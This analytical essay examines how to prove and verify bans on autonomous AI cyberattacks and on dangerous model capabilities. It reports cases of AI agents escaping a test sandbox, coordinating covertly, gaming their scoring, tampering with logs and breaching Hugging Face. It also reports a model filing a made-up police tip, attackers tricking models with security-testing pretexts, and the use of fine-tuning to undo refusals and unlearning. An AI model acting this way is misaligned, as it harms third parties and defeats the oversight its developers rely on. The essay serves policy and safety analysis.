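Since 2025, investigators have been able to study real attacks carried out mostly by AI. To prove that somebody broke a ban on autonomous cyberattacks, an accuser would need to show that the attacker used AI, that the AI acted without human direction, and that a particular government or group ran it. One of these facts can be clear while the others remain in doubt.

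Most of these attacks used an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. The victim's computers log what reached them, such as connections, commands and failed logins. The machine that runs the agent, or the company that provides the model, may hold people's instructions, the model's replies and often its written reasoning, but the victim seldom has access to these records.

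### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write programs and run commands, and spent ten days investigating. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

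Human operators chose the targets. Their software then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary security-testing tools that anyone can download.

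Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

The campaign would have violated a ban on attacks in which AI does most of the work, but it might not have violated a ban on attacks without human approval, because a person approved the most important steps. The 80 to 90% figure measures AI's share of the work and doesn't show whether the second ban would apply, since an attacker could leave nearly all the work to AI and still make every major decision.

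Anthropic regarded the pace of the operation as proof that the AI was working autonomously. At the peak, the attackers sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced thousands per second and corrected the figure a day later.) Nobody can type or read that fast, so software must have been sending the requests, but a person could still have approved each stage. The pace was striking only in Anthropic's own records. Ordinary scanning software can probe a network much faster than a few times a second, so the victims would have had little reason to suspect AI.

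Claude also made mistakes that a human hacker would be less likely to make. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but did not publish its reasons. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the company had released no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let others look for the same attackers. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, doubted that the attackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often refused or frustrated everyone else. The attacks and tests of 2026 have largely answered Tentler's doubt, but not Beaumont's objection. Without the evidence, nobody outside Anthropic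 can judge how strongly it points to China.

Anthropic's logs provided the decisive evidence that the group used AI and that humans played a limited role. The company acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had logs. About 30 organisations would each have had records of an attempted break-in, but might never have connected those records.

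### Malware that calls a language model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. It sent requests over the internet to an open-weight Chinese model and received commands for collecting documents from the infected computer. Google said it had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, was still experimental and used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code to avoid detection by antivirus software.

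Software like this has to contain its *prompts*, the text of its requests to the model. It often contains a key too, which works like a password and identifies an account with the model's provider. An analyst who finds them knows that the program calls a model, and the provider can use the key to look up the account. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne searched a large collection of malware for prompts and keys. One program they found used an OpenAI web address that OpenAI retired in November 2023, so somebody probably wrote the program before then.

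Prompts are much weaker evidence about autonomy. People had written PROMPTSTEAL's requests in advance, and the model only turned them into commands.

Prompts may also reveal little about who is responsible. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The program did use AI, but researchers at New York University had built it as a prototype. It used an open-weight model that can run on a private machine without involving a provider.

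### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an AI attack that no human had ordered. The company announced on 16 July that intruders had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous agent system, which had carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived computing environments. The company did not know which model the agents used or who ran them, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

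The agents belonged to OpenAI, which later explained in a technical report that it had been testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in exploiting software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

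The agents looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and on 8 July they used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and found access credentials that its users had accidentally made public. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

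OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents exchanging messages through the package server, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests two days later.

OpenAI identified its own role only after another alert on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging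 Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI was identified as the responsible party nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's machines. This was fast compared with how long governments have taken to blame each other for cyberattacks, and the result was unusually certain. But it depended on OpenAI finding the evidence, contacting Hugging Face and admitting what had happened, none of which a government that had ordered such an attack would do.

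While fighting off the intruders, Hugging Face was also lucky enough to retrieve some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had taken over. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of the evidence, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face inferred from these logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests. A spy with the same access would probably have taken much more, so this supports OpenAI's account.

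*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents using the unauthorised message system. The review found that agents had worked for days on ways to make the scoring system accept cheating, and that their attempts included tampering with logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. An inspector who used a developer's logs as evidence would also need to check that agents had not tampered with them.

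### Accidents and excuses

Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. The Chinese government would probably have said that the attack was a test gone wrong, and many American officials would not have believed it.

Such a defence is more plausible now than it would have been in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left a test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also reported that an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during its cyber testing.

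From the victim's side, a deliberate attack and a test that escaped containment can look the same. The instructions that distinguish them are in the accused party's records, so a ban that covered only deliberate attacks would be very hard to enforce. An agreement could instead hold each government responsible for attacks by agents on its territory, regardless of intent, and require it to report accidents within days. An accuser would still have to show where the agents ran, but not that somebody ordered the attack. Governments might resist this because it would make them answerable for their companies' mistakes.

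### Logs that attackers left behind

Much of the other good evidence from 2026 comes from careless criminals. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes how researchers at OALABS, a security research group, analysed more than 1,000 agent sessions from a hacked server. The attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's similar tool, Codex, on the server and used the machine as a base for other attacks. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* explains that a friend of the researchers copied the attacker's files before cleaning up the server.

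Those files contained evidence for all three facts. The model's written reasoning and the list of tools it used showed that AI had done most of the work. The attacker's instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps by looking for flaws, writing code and collecting passwords. The logs also showed who the attacker was and that he was in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

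Another security company, Gambit Security, found 28 chat sessions between Russian-speaking hackers and an agent made by the software company Cursor. The sessions were on an exposed server that Gambit linked to a ransomware group. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that the hackers repeatedly told the agent they were carrying out legitimate security tests. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign made similar claims. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group has studied other prompt histories that hackers exposed by accident.

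These cases are a poor guide to the evidence a competent military unit would leave behind. Investigators know so much about these attacks because the attackers made mistakes, and attackers who made none are missing from the published record. The lack of a publicly documented state attack run entirely by AI is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

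Even complete logs are useful only if somebody examines them. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 think up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model submitted a made-up witness account to a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page did not contain a description.

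The notification email went to the police department's spam folder. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server or worked around restrictions on data. It said the harm was minimal, and it suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

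The tip was not a cyberattack, but the conditions for detecting it were unusually good. Anthropic had the logs and no wish to break any rule, and the police had the text on file. But the tip gave a detective little reason to suspect that a machine had written it. A government trying to hide an AI operation could expect to stay undetected for much longer than 72 days.

### How much each sign should count

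Investigators have published several signs that AI carried out an attack. The likelihood ratios below compare an attack run by an AI agent with one run by people using ordinary tools. They are rough guesses, meant only to show how much the signs differ in strength as evidence.

| Sign | What it helps to show | Could a script or a skilled team produce it? | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | Some kind of automation | Yes, any scanning script | About 1 |
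| Adapting to many targets at once | An agent or a large team | A large team could, a simple script could not | 3 |
| Characteristic errors | A language model took part | Sometimes, since people and scripts also make mistakes | 4 |
| Code style | A model wrote some of the code | Easily, since many programmers use AI | 1.2 |
| Prompts or keys in the software | The software calls a model | Rarely, unless somebody planted them | 50 |
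| Provider's records | AI use and the human role | Hardly ever, if the records are genuine | Several hundred |

Speed is weak evidence that AI ran an operation, even in the Hugging Face case. The 17,600 actions averaged one every 22 seconds over about four and a half days. A script could work much faster, and a human team working in shifts could keep up that pace. The variety of the actions was more informative than their number, since the agents tried several methods and built on one another's discoveries. A human team might do the same, but it would need many skilled people.

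Errors typical of AI agents are useful as evidence mainly to someone who can read the agent's logs. When Claude reported a password that did not work, Anthropic could see the false claim. The victim could have seen at most a failed login, which also happens when a person mistypes a password.

Prompts and keys are strong evidence of an AI attack when investigators find them, but most AI attacks won't leave any with the victim. Suppose investigators find them after 5% of attacks by agents and 0.1% of other attacks. Finding them then has a likelihood ratio of 50, while not finding them has a ratio of about 0.95, which hardly lowers the probability that an agent was involved.

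If an investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that an agent ran an attack, the odds are 1 to 4. The victim's logs show high speed, adaptation to many targets and characteristic errors, and the investigator treats these as independent. The calculation is:

1/4 × 1 × 3 × 4 = 3

The odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that an agent ran the attack. That would justify an investigation, but it is far from proof. Attackers can also remove or fake most of the signs, and each sign becomes less reliable once attackers know investigators look for it.

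These signs are almost no help in determining whether a person directed the attack. In Anthropic's example, a person's approval took two to ten minutes after hours of automated work, and a victim would see at most a short pause. An attack in which a person approves every major step can leave the same traces on the victim's systems as one in which nobody approves anything, so nearly all the victim's evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on this question. Only records from the attacker or the provider can settle the question, and even these may not show whether a person who clicked "approve" had read anything.

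AI may also make it harder to identify attackers from their working hours, tools and code. An agent can work around the clock with tools that anyone can download, and its code may resemble what the same model writes for other customers. The provider's account records could help, though attackers can use false names and stolen accounts. Investigators would still have to connect the attackers to a government, as with the Chinese hackers of the 2010s.

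A ban on autonomous attacks would therefore be easiest to enforce when the attacker uses a commercial model. The provider could notice the activity, preserve its records and tell the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025. An agreement could require providers to keep such records, but this would also give governments a reason to run models themselves.

### A hardened network for $168

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. In 2025, an investigator could argue that skilled people must have directed any break-in at a well-defended company. That argument is now much weaker.

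AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which it called Zero Energy. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

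Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

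The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could do with them. No security team tried to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company's defenders might have noticed the intrusion within 15 hours. Still, the network was not easy to attack, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

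AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI defines this level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A government with such a model could order an attack in one sentence and have the model plan and carry it out, so that sentence might be the only evidence of human involvement.

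The low cost also makes verification harder. A charge of $168 would not stand out in any government's budget, and 15 hours of use would be a tiny share of a large data centre's activity. The $168 excludes the cost of developing the model, but a government needs to develop or steal one only once.

For now, OpenAI controls access to these models and could record how customers use them. But The Decoder reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's simulation of the small network. If that lag also held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result by about mid-2027. AISI cautions that its earlier findings do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big advances of 2026.

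An attacker could use an open-weight model privately by running it on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so that none of the stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

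## Inspecting a model that can be cheaply retrained

If a government runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider has logs that investigators could read after an attack. A capability restriction is supposed to avoid this problem, because it forbids the model itself, and inspectors can test a model before anyone uses it. Suppose inspectors get full access, through a challenge inspection or with the owner's consent, and have the weights of a suspect model on a computer they control.

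Inspectors can prove that a model is able to do the forbidden thing by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers did not succeed. Testers can get better performance out of a model through better prompts, more attempts, tools or further training. Researchers call getting the best performance this way *elicitation*, and it can make an enormous difference.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. One test asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The larger model scored 0 because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the company's baseline for human experts. An inspector who tested only the released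 model would have reported that it had no ability in this area.

A model can score below its real ability by doing badly on purpose when it appears to be under test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger such as a particular phrase, can hide an ability from testers who don't know the trigger.

### The claim a capability ban needs

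A ban is worth little if the owner can add the forbidden skill the day after the inspectors leave. It has to cover what the model could become with a limited amount of work. The owner must be able to claim that no modification within a given budget of data, computation and tools would bring the model up to the forbidden level. As a formula:

highest reachable score = max, over all modifications costing no more than the budget, of the score after the modification

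The model complies if this maximum is below the forbidden level. Leaving the model alone counts as a modification that costs nothing, so the score of the *model snapshot*, meaning the exact parameters on the day of the inspection, cannot be higher than the maximum. The testers may also fail to get the best out of the snapshot. Luck aside, this gives:

score the testers measure ≤ snapshot's best score ≤ highest reachable score

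For example, suppose the forbidden level is 60 points, the snapshot scores 20, and the best of five modified versions scores 48. The inspectors then know that the maximum is at least 48, but a sixth modification might score 49 or 75. They could prove a violation by finding one version that reaches 60, but they could not prove compliance however many versions fell short.

The drafters would have to choose a retraining budget, and any choice would cause problems. With no limit, the ban would cover every model, because enough money can turn even an untrained model into a dangerous one. With a limit of several million dollars, a hospital might break the ban by holding an ordinary open-weight model that a foreign laboratory could retrain to design weapons. With a limit of a few thousand dollars, a government could comply with the ban, then spend slightly more on retraining when it wanted the banned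 capability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the maximum directly. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI then took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods.

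The first stage removed the refusals almost completely without damaging the model's general ability. In the second stage, the researchers trained one version on biology, using a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests. They compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created extra training data for that skill.

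Further training hardly improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which training on more hacking puzzles did not fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

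OpenAI's pre-release testing is the closest thing to a treaty inspection that any developer has published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. OpenAI had an incentive to get a result that let it release the model, but it also had better training methods than most attackers.

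Even so, the result is a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Their estimate also depends on the methods of 2025, and the maximum can rise as methods improve, even if the weights stay the same. They used o3 to write some of the training examples, and an attacker could now use a much stronger model.

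### Unlearned knowledge comes back

An owner who wants to pass an inspection could first try to remove the forbidden skill through *unlearning*, which is extra training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. Unlearning lowers test scores, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that a low score can reflect suppression instead of lasting removal, so the drop may be temporary.

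Researchers check this by training the model again. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on a model with 7 billion parameters, using questions about dangerous biology. After only 200 steps of further training, nearly all of the lost performance had returned. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples.)

This might only mean that the model had learned the subject again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tests this explanation. The researchers made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on a small part of the set, and asked about the rest. The models recovered much of the knowledge that the retraining had not covered, so most of it must still have been in the weights. In most of the models, some knowledge returned even after training on harmless material.

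A few methods resist retraining better. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) measured accuracy on a test where random guessing would score about 35%. Most methods pushed accuracy below 40%, but it rose to around 50% after five passes through a retraining set. With the paper's own method, it stayed below 40%. But developers of defences have often reported more resistance than others could confirm. Casper and colleagues found that developers typically claimed their defences could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while the best defence that outside testers had examined lasted only several hundred training steps.

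For an inspector, a model that has unlearned a skill is therefore nearly equivalent to one that still has it. The owner could remove the skill before a visit, let the inspectors run every test they wanted, and restore the skill the same afternoon.

### Models that never learned the skill

Retraining should take longer if the model never had the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous areas of biology. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else.

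The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defences could withstand.

The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more, and that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. They took their attack data from a set of biology, chemistry and hacking material that had cost its makers more than $200,000. That cost might stop a small group, but a government with its own biologists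 could easily afford it.

The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much retraining text after word-level filtering as after unlearning.

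*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which steers knowledge of a subject into chosen parameters during training so that the developer can remove them. This removal was also harder to reverse by retraining than ordinary unlearning.

### The strongest results of 2026

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported one of the largest improvements this November. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and used some of them in reverse, interrupting the training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters:

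| Defence | Retraining text needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. If that continued, very large models might become expensive to retrain. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. It is also less than a hundredth of the text used in the attack that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Those two figures are not directly comparable, though, because predicting medical papers is a different test from answering questions about threats.

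Other defences try to make a finished model keep refusing dangerous requests after retraining. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, treats this as a contest in which the developer picks the weights that minimise the worst an attacker can do. Their method, PATCHER, trains a model against long simulated attacks. How well it worked depended heavily on which data the attacker used. After retraining on one harmful dataset, the protected model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. After retraining on another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%.

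Longer training also defeats many of these defences. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six of them to four models and trained on harmful examples for longer than usual. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the developer would have released. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks damaged the model's general ability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to its target. Every model had at least one serious weakness that an attacker could exploit while preserving at least 90% of the model's score on a general test.

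The last two studies measured models' willingness to help, which matters less for a capability ban than their knowledge does. A model that could design a weapon but refuses still has the capability. The two studies mainly show that inspectors should never count a refusal as evidence of inability.

### Can anyone certify slow relearning?

The ban's central claim can also be turned around. Instead of asking how much skill an attacker can add within a budget, an inspector can ask for the smallest budget that restores a forbidden skill:

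steps to restore the skill = min, over all attacks in an agreed family, of the steps each attack needs

A certificate of resistance would guarantee that this minimum is at least some number. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that such a guarantee cannot be based solely on how much information about the subject remains in the model. They construct a simple example whose output contains no information about the right answers but which learns them in a single step. How fast a model learns also depends on how its parameters are arranged, and two arrangements that give identical answers to every question can learn at different speeds.

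Rosati and colleagues tested a rearrangement that takes little compute on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. It left the model's answers unchanged but allowed the model to reach 69% accuracy on the attacker's training questions after 293 steps, the same as the unfiltered model. Without the rearrangement, the filtered model reached 59%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to attackers who use this method.

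That goes further than their evidence. On questions that were not in the training set, the rearranged filtered model reached 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so some benefit of filtering may have survived, though three runs of each are too few to be sure. The test also ran for far fewer steps than the original 10,000. Still, the test shows that a defence can look strong only because nobody has yet tried the right attack.

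The trick also works in reverse, which is a bigger problem for inspectors. An owner could use it to make a model full of dangerous knowledge appear to lack that knowledge. Inspectors then couldn't reliably tell it from a filtered model by retraining both briefly and seeing which learns faster. Rosati and colleagues rearranged the unfiltered model so that it typically needed 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 150 for the ordinary filtered model.

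### Skills that are not in the weights

An attacker can also make a model more capable without changing any of its parameters. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, divides up its work and lets it try again. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology gains to the web browser and the removal of refusals. They estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. A government could make that many attempts on its own copy of a target's software, but on a live network the failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

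Tools weaken the case for filtering in particular. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second defence, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. A model that knows nothing about a subject may still be worse at finding the right passage, as a human novice is, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

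Several models working together can also do things that none of them can do alone. One might plan an attack, a second write the code and a third check it, and each could pass its own inspection. Harack and colleagues list testing such systems as an unsolved problem. People can also merge the parameters of two models into one. A capability ban would therefore have to apply to the whole system, including software and outside models that the owner could quickly add.

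### What inspectors could certify, and for how long

Testing is still useful. Inspectors who do their own worst-case fine-tuning can estimate the maximum much better than they could from the snapshot. Suppose they are 30% sure that a model could reach the forbidden level within the budget. If testing the snapshot would reveal this 15% of the time, a clean result lowers their suspicion only to 27%. If their own fine-tuning would reveal it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers it to 8%.

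Inspectors could gain a further margin of safety by retraining the model with ten times the budget set in the treaty. If it still stayed well below the forbidden level, that would be fairly reassuring. But the inspectorate would need engineers and computers to match those of a leading AI company, and if the retraining succeeded, it would create the system that the treaty bans. The owner would also worry that the weights could be stolen. The agreed code that Harack describes might prevent this if the hardware were secure enough.

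Filtering the training data can make a skill harder to restore, if the owner really filtered it. Since an owner can fake slow relearning, inspectors would need evidence from the original training. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic records that could prove how a developer trained a model without revealing the data. These records would have to begin before training, so they could not prove how existing models were trained.

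A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one parameter in a model gives a completely different one. Inspectors could record the hash of the model they tested and compare it with the hash of the model in use. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a check of this kind could catch an owner who submitted a weaker model for testing. But a matching hash covers only that copy. It does not rule out a retrained copy on another machine, and every honest update changes the hash too, so a developer that improved its model each week would need a new round of tests each week. (Software updates to weapons raise the same problem.)

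| Check | What it certifies | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful test | This snapshot has the skill | Permanently |
| Failed test | These testers did not find the skill | Until someone changes the model or tries a better method |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | An estimate of what a given budget can reach | Until methods, data or tools improve |
| Filtered training data | Restoring the skill costs more | Until someone pays that cost or finds a cheaper attack |
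| Matching hash | This copy is the one the inspectors tested | Only while the check continues |

How often would the inspectors have to return? If the owner starts retraining as soon as they leave, a certificate that the model lacks a skill lasts for:

hours = chip-hours needed to restore the skill ÷ chips available

The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used 34 chip-hours without fully restoring the skill, so assume that success takes ten times as much, or 340. Retraining a model with 100 times as many parameters on the same text would take roughly 34,000. If the work divides perfectly among the chips, the certificate lasts this long:

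| Chips available | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (one rack) | 11 hours | 44 days |
| 200 | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 34 hours |

If inspections came every 90 days, the owner of the smaller model and a single rack could have the forbidden skill more than 99% of the time. Even the larger model would have it about half the time. Before each visit, the owner would only need a few minutes to reload the clean copy. If Glarou and Jaggi's twentyfold improvement over filtering carried over in full, retraining the smaller model would take nine days instead of 11 hours, which is still much too short for inspections 90 days apart.

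More frequent visits would not solve this, because the owner could retrain a copy on machines that the inspectors have never seen. The number of chips in the formula has to include the chips in those machines. A capability restriction that relies on retraining taking a lot of compute therefore needs a reliable count of an owner's chips, which verifiers of compute restrictions already struggle to get.

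## Autonomous weapons and pledges of human control

Governments have spent longer negotiating over autonomous weapons than over any other use of AI. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014. Many of the proposed rules would let armies keep armed drones as long as a person chooses what they attack, so the same aircraft could be legal or illegal depending on how it is operated.

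### Why the aircraft looks the same

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera, radio, computer and explosive. The piloted drone's software shows a person the camera feed and waits for an order to attack, while the autonomous drone's software starts the attack without one. Many piloted drones can already carry out most steps of an attack themselves. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe weapons that find, track and rank their own targets and then wait for a "go" signal. They write that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

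A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to verify than a pledge of human control, because inspectors could see that most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. But armies that depend on drones would be very unlikely to agree to it.

Watching a drone attack isn't enough to establish whether a human controlled it either. Radio silence might suggest that there is no pilot, but some pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, and an autonomous drone can transmit video just as a piloted one does. In Ukraine, some drones let the pilot pick a target and then finish the attack by themselves if jamming cuts the radio link.

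Evidence from an attack may prove little about whether a human controlled the weapon, as an incident in Libya shows. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a data connection to their operator. It did not establish whether any of them had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator always had to press the button. The panel could identify the type of drone but could not determine from that which mode it was in.

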